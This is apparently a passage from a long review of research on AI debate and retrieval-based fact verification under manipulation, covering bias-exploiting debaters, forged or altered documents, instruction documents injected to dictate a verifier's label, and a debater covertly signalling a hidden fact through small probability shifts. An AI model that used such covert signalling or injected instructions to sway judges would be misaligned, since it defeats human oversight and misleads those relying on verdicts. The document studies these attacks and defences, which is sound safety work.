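The way debaters present the facts can also influence a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with four detective stories that had known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story, and neither was supposed to invent facts or use outside evidence. Each AI began with facts selected to help its side, then made an argument and a rebuttal.

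The researchers created 68 debates. In 64 of them, one side tried to exploit a bias in human judgement by emphasising early information to anchor the judge's view, speaking at greater length, or using jargon or logical fallacies such as straw men. This was sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then named the culprit.

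On average, the styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Switching a style from one side to the other would change the verdicts by about twice that, or 17 points. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The facts of the story were the same throughout, although the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason.

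Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested each one on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the style moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Because of this screening, an ordinary debater using these styles would probably have less effect. But a determined debater could test drafts on AI models in the same way, so the screening makes the result more relevant to deliberate manipulation.

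A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. If a rewritten speech included a straw man, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the original version. The experiment therefore shows that these styles can influence people who read a debate, but not whether a capable opponent could have undone the effect by pointing them out.

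Speaking order appeared to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the culprits in one pair may have been easier to identify.

After giving their verdicts, 30% of the people who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side using the style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the rest had chosen it 63% of the time. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been quicker to find fault with a side they had already rejected. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. The people who pointed to physical evidence may just have been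 better at the task, so a useful next step would be to test whether telling judges to focus on it makes them more accurate.

### What a debater can communicate besides the verdict

A debater may also want to influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglect. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate. There are usually many ways to win a debate, so the debater can choose one that serves another purpose.

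Ann could do this in Halvern by quoting only the parts of the inspection report that make the council look careless when she proves that it acted because of the cracks. Ben is arguing that noise was the reason, so he gains nothing by defending the council's maintenance record. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition depends on opposed interests, and Ann and Ben are opposed only on the question the judge will decide. If the same judge later hears a case about who should pay for the repairs, Ann's choice of quotations could still affect that decision.

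Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 debate protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step. The protocol tolerates small errors in these probabilities, and Alice can use this to send a signal. She raises all the probabilities by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true, and lowers them all by Δ if it is false.

The signal is hard to detect at any one step, but it accumulates over many steps. For example, if a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, one toss gives almost no evidence about which. After 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is either 5,100 or 4,900, and the standard deviation is only about 50, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

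Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up and K is the procedure's sensitivity limit. The information that the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until most of it has been revealed.

With K = 5, Δ would have to be below 1/12,000, and Δ²T would take more than 144 million steps to reach 1. That number depends on the proof's constants and is only rough, but it suggests that Alice would do much better by choosing which evidence to present.

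A simpler example in the paper's appendix supports this. A search must return any one correct item from a list. If a hidden fact is true, three-quarters of the correct items are in the second half of the list; if it is false, only one-quarter are. When an honest search picks a correct item at random and it falls in the second half, that single result raises the probability of the hidden fact from 50% to 75%. A searcher who favours one half of the list can send a stronger signal without ever returning a wrong item.

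The theorems measure how much someone could learn about the hidden fact from the debate, whether or not the judge notices. They don't measure deception, though a debater could presumably use the same freedom to hint at something false.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps, as well as her error on a single step. Averaging helps expose a deliberate signal because random errors tend to cancel out over many steps. With this check, an honest Alice who is right still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while an Alice who shifts every probability by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150.

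This check covers signals below the earlier limit of 1/(16d) only if W is greater than 256, and a longer window takes the verifier more work to check. Alice could also stay just below the new limit, which would make Δ²T about T/(d²W). To keep the leak constant, the window would have to grow in proportion to the length of the debate. The check also can't catch Ann in Halvern, because all of her quotations are exact and there is no error to average.

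## Measuring how verdicts worsen as documents are falsified

In the invented Halvern case, rewriting one order was enough to change the verdict on the bridge. A real verifier might detect the forgery, use facts learned in training, or give more weight to the unaltered documents. Measuring how often forgeries change verdicts requires falsifying documents and counting the wrong verdicts.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how verdicts worsen as documents are falsified, using GPE, a benchmark of 638 claims about politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life. The claims came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, news outlets, and official bodies such as the World Health Organization. An AI agent searched for documents about each claim, and a language model proposed one of six labels, which human annotators then confirmed or corrected.

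The verifier gets three of the documents that the agent found. The researchers replace none, one, two or all three of them with false ones, so the contamination ratio of the retrieved set is 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

The false documents are of four kinds, which the researchers tested separately:

- Invented documents are fluent passages that a language model wrote to mislead other models.
- Targeted documents argue for a particular wrong label, usually the opposite of the right one.
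- Altered documents are genuine news or official texts in which a decisive fact, such as a date, a quantity or a cause, has changed. Halvern's rewritten order would belong here.
- Instruction documents pose as official notices and tell the verifier to ignore everything else and give a certain label.

### Four ways to read three documents

In direct judgement, a model reads the claim and the documents and picks a label in one step. The other three methods split the task into several steps.

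*Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents RAFTS. A model writes one short argument that the claim is true and another that it is false, both based on the retrieved documents. If the documents offer nothing for one side, the model should say so. The final step bases the verdict on the two arguments and up to ten worked examples of similar claims, without access to the documents.

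According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), SAFE splits a text into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with up to five rounds of Google searches per fact.

In the original version of STEEL, from *Re-Search for The Truth* (2024), a model answers "true", "false" or "not enough information" and states its confidence, which the system scales down because models tend to be overconfident. If the evidence is insufficient or the confidence is too low, the system keeps a summary of what it has established and searches again. It also discards pages from known fake-news sites.

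In GPE, all four methods received the same three documents, and none could search for better ones. This makes the comparison fair, but it also prevents STEEL from searching again when the evidence is poor, as it usually does. That may not matter much, because repeated searching improved STEEL's F1 score by only about two points over a single search in the original tests. However, nobody had deliberately planted false pages in those tests.

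### Accuracy with one, two and three false documents

Wang and colleagues ran every method on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of claims that got exactly the right label. Three figures in a cell are for one, two and three false documents.

| Model and kind of false document | Direct | RAFTS | SAFE | STEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 50.2 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
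| GPT-5.4, invented | 46.2 / 26.3 / 4.2 | 27.3 / 19.1 / 15.4 | 32.9 / 23.5 / 3.8 | 44.2 / 29.0 / 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4, targeted | 37.9 / 29.9 / 8.9 | 14.1 / 19.0 / 13.5 | 21.2 / 19.0 / 5.8 | 35.9 / 31.7 / 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4, altered | 38.7 / 33.2 / 18.2 | 9.2 / 7.1 / 9.1 | 16.8 / 11.0 / 4.4 | 32.9 / 17.1 / 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4, instructions | 40.9 / 7.5 / 1.9 | 22.3 / 17.1 / 14.6 | 27.1 / 13.2 / 2.8 | 52.5 / 53.3 / 42.8 |
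| DeepSeek, none | 52.7 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek, invented | 46.1 / 35.3 / 11.6 | 39.2 / 35.0 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 21.2 / 4.7 | 39.5 / 35.9 / 17.7 |
| DeepSeek, targeted | 39.3 / 37.9 / 14.7 | 43.4 / 33.1 / 23.4 | 28.4 / 23.0 / 3.4 | 38.2 / 32.8 / 19.4 |
| DeepSeek, altered | 39.2 / 30.4 / 8.8 | 31.5 / 26.5 / 12.2 | 27.1 / 16.6 / 5.6 | 30.6 / 22.7 / 9.4 |
| DeepSeek, instructions | 47.5 / 37.8 / 1.9 | 49.4 / 47.0 / 21.9 | 39.5 / 35.4 / 2.0 | 52.5 / 49.2 / 29.2 |

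On GPT-5.4, a single invented document reduced the accuracy of RAFTS, which deliberately considers both sides, from 51.7% to 27.3%. The accuracy of direct judgement, which reads everything at once, fell from 50.2% to 46.2%, a drop small enough that it might be due to chance.

When all three documents are invented, RAFTS overtakes direct judgement: it is right 15.4% of the time, against 4.2%. Neither result is useful to an organiser, since picking one of the six labels at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Direct judgement scores far below chance because the invented documents lead it to a wrong answer.

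The early gap was smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where RAFTS lost 10.6 points with one invented document and direct judgement lost 6.6. With one targeted document, RAFTS lost less than direct judgement, 6.4 points against 13.4. On GPT-5.4, RAFTS lost more than direct judgement with a single false document, whatever its kind. Its early weakness therefore depends a good deal on the model.

An organiser choosing between RAFTS and direct judgement has to guess how many documents an adversary will replace. On GPT-5.4, RAFTS scores 18.9 points lower than direct judgement when one document is fabricated and 11.2 points higher when all three are. If every attack takes one of these two forms, RAFTS gives more correct verdicts overall only when at least 63% of attacks replace all three documents. On DeepSeek, the threshold is about 41%. RAFTS also used about twice as many tokens per claim as direct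 judgement on DeepSeek, based on the paper's figures for genuine documents.

Altered documents lowered accuracy the most, to an average of 19.4% across both models, all four methods and every level of contamination. The average was 24.3% with targeted documents, 25.9% with invented ones and 29.6% with instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the altered text keeping the style and apparent source of a genuine report, with only the facts that decide the claim changed.

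Checking one fact at a time, as SAFE does, gave no general protection. SAFE was the least accurate method on DeepSeek in almost every condition, although with genuine documents it used nearly four times as many tokens per claim as direct judgement. This isn't very surprising, because every check relies on the same false documents.

STEEL stood out against instruction documents. On GPT-5.4, it judged 53.3% of claims correctly with two of them and 42.8% with three, while direct judgement fell to 7.5% and 1.9%. Wang and colleagues credit its stages, which can detect text that reads like an instruction, hold back uncertain evidence, and keep the raw documents out of the final decision. Keeping the documents out can't be enough alone, because RAFTS does this too, and one instruction document cut its accuracy from 51.7% to 22.3% on GPT-5.4. STEEL had no such advantage against altered documents,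 and its accuracy was 6.3% with three of them.

### Do opposing arguments push verdicts towards the middle?

Exact accuracy treats "half true" and "false" as equally bad answers to a true claim, so Wang and colleagues also report a partial-credit score. They put five labels in order (false, mostly false, half true, mostly true, true) and deduct a quarter of a mark for each step between the verdict and the right label. Calling a true claim "half true" earns half a mark, and calling it "false" earns nothing. "Uncertain" earns a full mark when it is the right label and nothing otherwise.

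RAFTS looks much less fragile when measured by partial credit. On GPT-5.4, one invented document lowered its score from 82.5 to 70.5, while direct judgement fell from 77.2 to 73.8. RAFTS lost 24.4 points of exact accuracy but only 12.0 of partial credit. That is about half a mark for each right verdict lost, equal to the two steps from "true" to "half true". Direct judgement lost fewer right verdicts, but it lost about 0.85 of a mark on each, which is close to a complete reversal.

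The same comparison works at every level of contamination. If A is exact accuracy and S is the partial-credit score, both in percent, then the average credit for a wrong verdict is

(S − A) / (100 − A)

because every right verdict earns a full mark. For invented documents on GPT-5.4, this gives:

| False documents | Credit per wrong verdict, direct | Credit per wrong verdict, RAFTS |
|---|---|---|
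| 0 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

As the number of false documents grows, direct judgement's errors get much worse, while those of RAFTS stay near half a mark. A verifier that answered "half true" to every claim would show a similar pattern, since it would earn at least half a mark on every claim whose right label wasn't "uncertain". So it seems likely that writing out a case for each side pulls GPT-5.4's verdicts towards the middle. This is an inference from averages, and Wang and colleagues don't draw it.

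Their results for smaller claims suggest the same thing. They split some of the compound claims into parts and labelled 355 of these. With genuine documents and GPT-5.4, SAFE labelled 77.7% of the parts correctly and RAFTS only 51.5%, but the two methods' partial-credit scores were closer, at 87.5 and 80.8. A single fact is usually just true or false, so a method that gets almost half of the labels wrong but still earns four-fifths of the available credit is probably hedging, even with genuine documents.

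DebateCV, the system in which two debaters argue from the same documents, had a similar problem. He and colleagues found that, before any special training, its moderator wrongly answered "not enough evidence" 9.4% of the time and "conflicting evidence" 26.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% and 12.6% for a single model without a debate. They suspect that the moderator was avoiding any verdict that contradicted one of the debaters.

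Training the moderator on debates about claims with known answers largely fixed this. The two error rates fell to 2.0% and 1.5%, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%. The tendency towards middle verdicts may therefore come from the judge's lack of training rather than from opposing arguments as such. But He and colleagues never gave the trained moderator falsified documents. A judge that has learned to avoid "conflicting evidence" might do worse on a manipulated pool of documents, where that verdict is often the best one available.

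Xu's judges, who read conflicting evidence without advocates, had the opposite fault of picking a side too often. Perhaps advocates make judges hedge, although the two experiments also used different models and claims.

In the GPE figures, an average of half a mark could also come from a mixture of near misses and complete reversals, with few "half true" verdicts. Some of direct judgement's worst-looking errors may be cautious answers, because GPT-5.4 earned zero whether it judged the three documents unreliable and answered "uncertain" or accepted them. The averages don't show how often each method gave each label, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

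Whether a hedged verdict is better than a confident mistake depends on how the verdict is used. A person who reads "half true" may look for the missing inspection report, but a training process that rewards a model according to the label would only receive a less accurate signal.

### Why RAFTS is a poor stand-in for debate

The GPT-5.4 results are only weak evidence against debate, because RAFTS lacks most of what makes debate work in theory. One model writes both arguments and isn't rewarded for winning. Neither argument answers the other, so neither can expose the other's weaknesses. RAFTS has no second turn, which Ann needed to point out that Ben's article was out of date. Its final step also can't check quotations, because it doesn't have the documents.

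These gaps also suggest why one false document does so much harm. Suppose that two genuine documents give cracks as the reason for Halvern's ban and an invented one gives noise. In direct judgement, the model compares two documents against one. In the last step of RAFTS, it compares two fluent arguments, one for each side, and its verdict may not reflect that the argument for noise rests on a single source. With three invented documents, arguing both sides becomes useful because the model still has to write a case for cracks, which it might build from memory or from contradictions in the forgeries. This would explain the reversal, though nobody has tested it.

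RAFTS also dates from 2024, when Yue and colleagues built it for GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. At the time, it had a higher F1 score than any rival on each of three fact-checking datasets. The team retrieved five documents from sources they considered reliable, such as Wikipedia, and acknowledged that they hadn't examined how robust the retrieval was.

GPE is limited because Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. With 638 claims, the margin of error on a figure near 50% is about four points either way, so sampling error alone can't explain why RAFTS and direct judgement swap ranks. But one run isn't enough to tell how much the results depend on the particular forgeries or the wording of the prompts. RAFTS on GPT-5.4 was right more often with two targeted documents (19.0%) than with one (14.1%), which may reflect such variation.

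The retrieved sets are also very small. One false document among three is a third of the evidence, and many real systems read more than three documents. GPE can't show what one false document in ten would do, so extending the curve down to 10% would be a guess, particularly for RAFTS, which might need only one false document to write a convincing argument.

### A similar reversal between agents that talk

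A better-controlled experiment found the same kind of reversal. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss a question and agree on an answer. Beforehand, one, two or all three copies read a false passage about the question, and the rest read nothing extra. None was told to deceive or to defend a side, so this was a cooperative discussion, not debate in the sense used for scalable oversight.

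The baseline for the discussion was a majority vote among three copies of the model that never talked, with the same number misinformed. Two well-informed copies can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion, so the baseline is needed to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting.

When one copy was misinformed, discussion never did significantly better than the silent vote. On questions of moral judgement, it did worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the copies settled the answer by voting. When two or three copies were misinformed, discussion helped in most cases, by up to 24 points. The exception was Llama 3.3, which did worse on commonsense questions after discussion.

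Becker and colleagues repeated the runs with one and with three misinformed copies using three random seeds, and calculated confidence intervals, so their result is more reliable than GPE's. As in GPE, they found that debate can make verdicts worse when most copies are well informed and somewhat better when most are misinformed. But the reason may be different. Misinformed copies were no more persuasive in an argument than well-informed ones, but they disagreed with the other copies far more often, which gave them more chances to change the others' minds.

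The experiment also separates the effect of false content from that of distraction. For a single model, a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, while irrelevant passages and empty filler usually lowered it by 6 points at most. Rewriting the same falsehood as a rumour, propaganda or a conspiracy theory made little difference, changing the odds of an error by a third at most.

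### Fabricated evidence that improves with each draft

A contamination ratio reflects how many documents are false but not how convincing they are. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) held the number of documents fixed and varied their quality.

The false claims were based on 1,600 genuine news articles in eight fields, including health, sport and politics. GPT-4.1 wrote three for each article: an easy one with obvious errors, a medium one that mixed truth and falsehood, and a hard one that stayed close to the article but distorted it. Each of the 4,800 claims had three pieces of fabricated evidence. The first drafts of this evidence were weak and resembled social media comments. The system then criticised and revised them over several rounds. Two misinformation experts judged 200 pieces without searching and rated 89.5% of them at least moderately credible.

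Each tested model read a claim with its evidence and gave a belief score from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Scores of 3 or below counted as correct, so a model could be undecided and still be marked correct. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| What GPT-5 read with the claim | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| First drafts | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
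| Evidence after one revision | 76.6% | 50.9% | 38.8% |
| Evidence after three revisions | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 was slightly more sceptical when given bad evidence than when given none. A single revision then cut its accuracy on hard claims from 99.0% to 38.8%. Further revisions had less effect, and accuracy was 24.6% after five rounds.

The quantity of evidence mattered surprisingly little. One piece from the third round, read alone, raised GPT-5's average belief score by 85.4%, and extra pieces added only modestly to that. But all the evidence GPT-5 read was forged, however many pieces it received, so the contamination ratio of the retrieved set was always 100%. Wan and colleagues never put a polished forgery beside a genuine document, whereas GPE does. Neither study shows what a single excellent forgery does among several true documents.

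Newer and larger models were no more accurate. On hard claims after three revisions, Llama3-8B was right 35.0% of the time and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B only 16.8%. Qwen-turbo scored 29.4% when it reasoned before answering and 55.0% when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it is given and gives more weight to a coherent story than to what it learned in training. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one model, and all the models tested are now well behind the best.

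The effect was milder on false claims that had circulated in the real world. Wan and colleagues took 250 such claims from 16 datasets, choosing ones that GPT-4.1 could already identify as false. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 57.2% after three revisions.

They also tested advice, using 800 everyday questions such as whether to get vaccinated. Fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often from cautious to risky ones. All 800 questions came from claims on which the evidence had already fooled GPT-5, so the rate for false evidence in general would be lower. In most cases, therefore, GPT-5 accepted the false claim but didn't change its advice.

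A more serious problem is that every claim in the main test is false. A model that disbelieved everything would score 100%, and GPT-5's 95.3% without evidence may partly reflect a habit of doubting surprising, unsupported claims. The study measures how easily evidence overcomes a model's doubts, but not how well the model tells true claims from false ones, which a judge also has to do.

### Warnings about what a document is for

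Polished forgeries are hard to disprove, so Wan and colleagues tried a defence that doesn't depend on disproving them. In Deceptive Intent Shielding, a second model, the analyst, reads the claim and the evidence and writes a short note on how the evidence is meant to influence the reader. The first model then reads the note, followed by the evidence, and gives its belief score as before.

The warnings improved GPT-5's accuracy considerably on evidence that had gone through three revisions:

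| Analyst | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.6% | 51.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 60.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

GPT-4.1 was the best analyst, but it had also written the forgeries. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially good at recognising deception of the kind it produces. An organiser rarely knows which model an adversary used, so the other two rows are probably the better guide. Even with GPT-4.1's help, GPT-5 was right on only 64.4% of the hard claims, compared with 95.3% when it had no evidence.

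The instructions to the analyst raise a further doubt, because they ask for a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true, and genuine evidence for a true claim does that too. Halvern's inspection report implies that the council acted because of the cracks, so an analyst following these instructions would presumably warn the judge about it. To check that deceptive intent is recognisable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it classified about 99% as supporting the claim. This shows that a model can tell which side a document supports, which is much easier than telling whether the document is honest.

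The test included no true claims or genuine evidence, so it can't measure how often the warnings would make a judge reject something true. Some of the improvement may come from making the model more suspicious of everything, which could only help in this test.

Becker and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning telling the models that the passage might be unreliable. In discussions that ended in a vote, the warning recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the passage was false and did not significantly reduce accuracy when it was true. In discussions that ended in consensus, it recovered up to 28 points, but the finding about true passages applies only to voting.

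## Setting rules for what debaters may cite

In the tests with falsified documents, the models had to work with whatever the researchers gave them. Someone running a debate, however, can set rules about evidence at each stage. Each rule blocks only some kinds of manipulation, and several also keep out true documents or slow down every debate.

### Saving the pool before assigning sides

Once Ann knows she must argue for cracks and Ben knows he must argue for noise, both have a reason to interfere with the documents. The organiser can therefore save a copy of the whole pool before assigning the sides. The copy should include each document's text, address and date, along with the search program and its settings, which determine the ranking. If the organiser publishes a short digital fingerprint of the copy, anyone can confirm later that it hasn't changed.

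If debaters may cite only copies that the organiser saved before the debate, they can't put up a web page between rounds and then cite it, and a document deleted during the debate stays available. The rule doesn't protect against earlier changes, so if someone rewrote the council's order last month, the organiser's copy will be the rewritten version.

The main drawback is that debaters can't look for anything new. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares a fact-checking system whose two AI debaters search again in every round with MADKE, an older system that retrieves documents once and keeps them fixed. On four sets of 200 claims, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% accuracy and MADKE 68.0% when both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The gap was much wider on Llama 3.3 70B, at 74.0% against 56.5%, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

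A narrower test suggests that keeping the documents fixed would lower accuracy only slightly. Jeong and colleagues also ran Tool-MAD with debaters who searched for the original claim in every round instead of rewriting their queries to answer the opponent. This is close to fixing the documents, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, or five claims in 200. Accuracy would probably fall more in disputes whose key terms emerge only during the argument. For one claim about who owned a Trinidadian newspaper, a search for its "ownership history" found only part of the information needed. A later query that named the two companies involved found the documents that settled the claim.

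The organiser should also specify the date that the question refers to. Tool-MAD's web search found that the police chief of Fort Myers had recently died, so a claim about the chief that was marked as true in the answer key now looked false.

A stricter rule would bar new evidence after the opening arguments. Liu and colleagues used a version of this rule in their detective-story debates, where rebuttals could reinterpret facts but not introduce new ones. The rule prevents a debater from saving a misleading document for the last turn, when the opponent can no longer answer. But it would also have stopped Ann from quoting the inspection report when Ben called the cracks a pretext. Barring new documents only in the final round would block fewer replies like hers.

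### Giving each debater a separate search

If both debaters read the same documents, neither can show the judge a document that the search missed. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, discuss whether a shared set of evidence supported a claim. Across six test sets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below to 8.5 points above that of a single copy of GPT-5 mini. The panel used a different model from the single copy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discussion.

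Ji also found that second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round, and that 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version of the agents' instructions tried. More rounds or better instructions can't supply a missing document. Ji suggests using different models or different evidence instead.

In Tool-MAD, one debater searches an archive of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each query returns three documents. The debaters have no assigned sides and try to agree, and a judge decides if they still can't after three rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, two archive searchers averaged 63.3% accuracy, two web searchers averaged 62.9%, and a mixed pair averaged 71.0%. The mixed pair beat both same-tool pairs on all four sets of claims, by at least 5.5 points. Each set has only 200 claims, so the consistent lead is more convincing than the gap on any single set.

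*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) describes a system that divides the evidence differently. It collects ten articles about a health claim and labels each one as supporting or refuting it. If the articles mostly agree, the system goes with the majority. Otherwise, it gives one debater supporting articles and the other an equal number of refuting articles, so they share none.

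Adding the debate raised the system's macro-F1 from 78.3 to 81.4 on one set of health claims and from 74.3 to 82.4 on another. On a third set, which experts had written from medical papers, the score fell from 85.5 to 83.1. These figures are the best of three runs.

Neither team planted, altered or removed any documents, so these gains aren't evidence of resistance to manipulation. Manipulation would probably affect the two designs quite differently.

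Suppose an adversary has a 30% chance of getting a false document into any one search. If the debaters share a search, both read the false document 30% of the time. If they search separately and the adversary's chances are independent, both read a false document only 9% of the time, but at least one does 51% of the time. Separate searches put false documents into more debates, but they also make it much more likely that at least one debater has clean evidence to answer with. This advantage shrinks if the same falsehood has reached both places the debaters search. Links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles show that this can happen.

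In the health system, both debaters' articles come from the same search, so if a document is missing from the results, neither debater can cite it. The system's equal-numbers rule can also make a planted minority of articles look larger than it is. To score agreement, the system subtracts the total weight of the refuting articles from that of the supporting ones, then divides by the total weight of all the articles. It holds a debate if the score is between −0.7 and 0.7.

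If eight genuine articles support a claim, two planted ones refute it, and all ten have the same weight, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The system then holds a debate with two articles on each side, so the planted articles go from 20% of the retrieved set to half of what the debaters cite. The weights offer little protection because they are based on features of a scientific paper, such as a section on limitations, and not on who published it.

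Separate searches also use more resources, so designers may want to let debaters skip them. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes one rule that lets each agent decide whether to search before speaking, based on its confidence, and another that requires every agent to search first. Mandatory search is safer if a debater may have learned a falsehood in training, since a debater confident in that falsehood could otherwise skip the search.

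### What an exact-quote check proves

The simplest rule is that quotations must match their sources. In the experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, software checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified.

Verifying quotations stops a debater from inventing them, and it helped. GPT-4 Turbo judged less accurately when the debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations. But judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to, so it would be safer for the software to delete them.

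A quote check compares a quotation with its source but doesn't check the source against what happened in Halvern. It therefore passes Ben's quotation from the council's rewritten order, just as it would pass an accurate quotation from a genuine one. Michael and colleagues could treat verified quotations as ground truth because the story itself determined the right answer, but a document about the real world doesn't determine what is true.

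A quote can match a genuine document and still mislead. If the order says that the council "did not act because of noise", Ben can quote "act because of noise" and pass the matching check. Removing punctuation also makes "No, cracks closed the bridge" and "No cracks closed the bridge" identical.

Context can also disappear by accident. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In two of the systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the passages copied word for word had lost context they needed.

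Other rules catch some of what a quote check misses:

| What Ben does | Exact-quote check | Check that the source supports the claim | Challenge to the source's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a sentence from the order | Fails him | Fails him | Unnecessary |
| Cuts "did not" from a quotation | Passes him | Fails him, if the checker reads the whole sentence | Passes him |
| Quotes the rewritten order | Passes him | Passes him | Fails him, if an original survives |
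| Presents three copies of one press release as three sources | Passes him | Passes him | Fails him, if someone traces the copies |
| Benefits from a deleted report | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to challenge |

### Verified quotations in scam-video debates

In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges handle misleading arguments made from genuine quotations. Their system, ScamCourt, decides whether an online video promotes a scam. One debater argues that it does and the other that it doesn't. Both use the same frames, title, description and transcript. Before the judge reads the debate, a program marks each citation as verified or unverified. The program verifies a quotation if it appears as one unbroken passage in the named source. It verifies a reference to a frame if the frame exists, whatever the debater says it shows.

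The judge's instructions explain that "verified" applies only to a quote's wording, not to the debater's interpretation of it. The paper's two worked examples show why this warning is needed, since all 13 citations passed in one debate and all 12 in the other, although one side was wrong each time. In one example, the debater who called an ordinary gift-card giveaway a scam had quoted it accurately.

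In the main test, GPT-5.5 used genuine content from the videos to argue for the wrong answer. The table shows how often such an argument changed a verdict the judge had got right without it. The judge read either the misleading opening alone or a full debate with both sides' openings and rebuttals.

| Judge | Misleading opening alone | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V 9B, no special training | 57.6% | 10.5% |
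| GLM-4.1V 9B, trained on labelled videos | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, trained on debates (ScamCourt) | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no special training | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on labelled videos | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on debates (ScamCourt) | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no special training | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Hearing the other side made every small model much harder to mislead, and training on debates helped further. Quote checking can't explain either improvement, since the misleading arguments used genuine material. Some of the improvement from training may come from familiarity with GPT-5.5's writing, since it also wrote the misleading arguments used in training. The judges could also see the video's frames and text, whereas someone judging a debate over a thousand documents usually can't check the originals.

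Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the Qwen version one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Innocent look-alikes called scams |
|---|---|---|
| Full ScamCourt | 93.4% | 4.4% |
| Judge trained on debates but deciding without one | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on labelled videos only | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| No training | 82.3% | 34.8% |

Showing the trained judge a debate barely changed its accuracy. The debate prevented false alarms on about nine of the 543 innocent videos that resembled scams. Every version included the citation checker, so the checker's own contribution is unknown. But debating with the checker did little for six larger models without special training, whose accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.2 points.

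### Checking that a source supports the claim

A stronger rule requires the cited source to support what the debater says about it. Many citations written by AI models would fail this rule. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts attributed to it only 39% to 77% of the time.

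The true rate may be somewhat better. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, but the model may not have meant it to cover them all.

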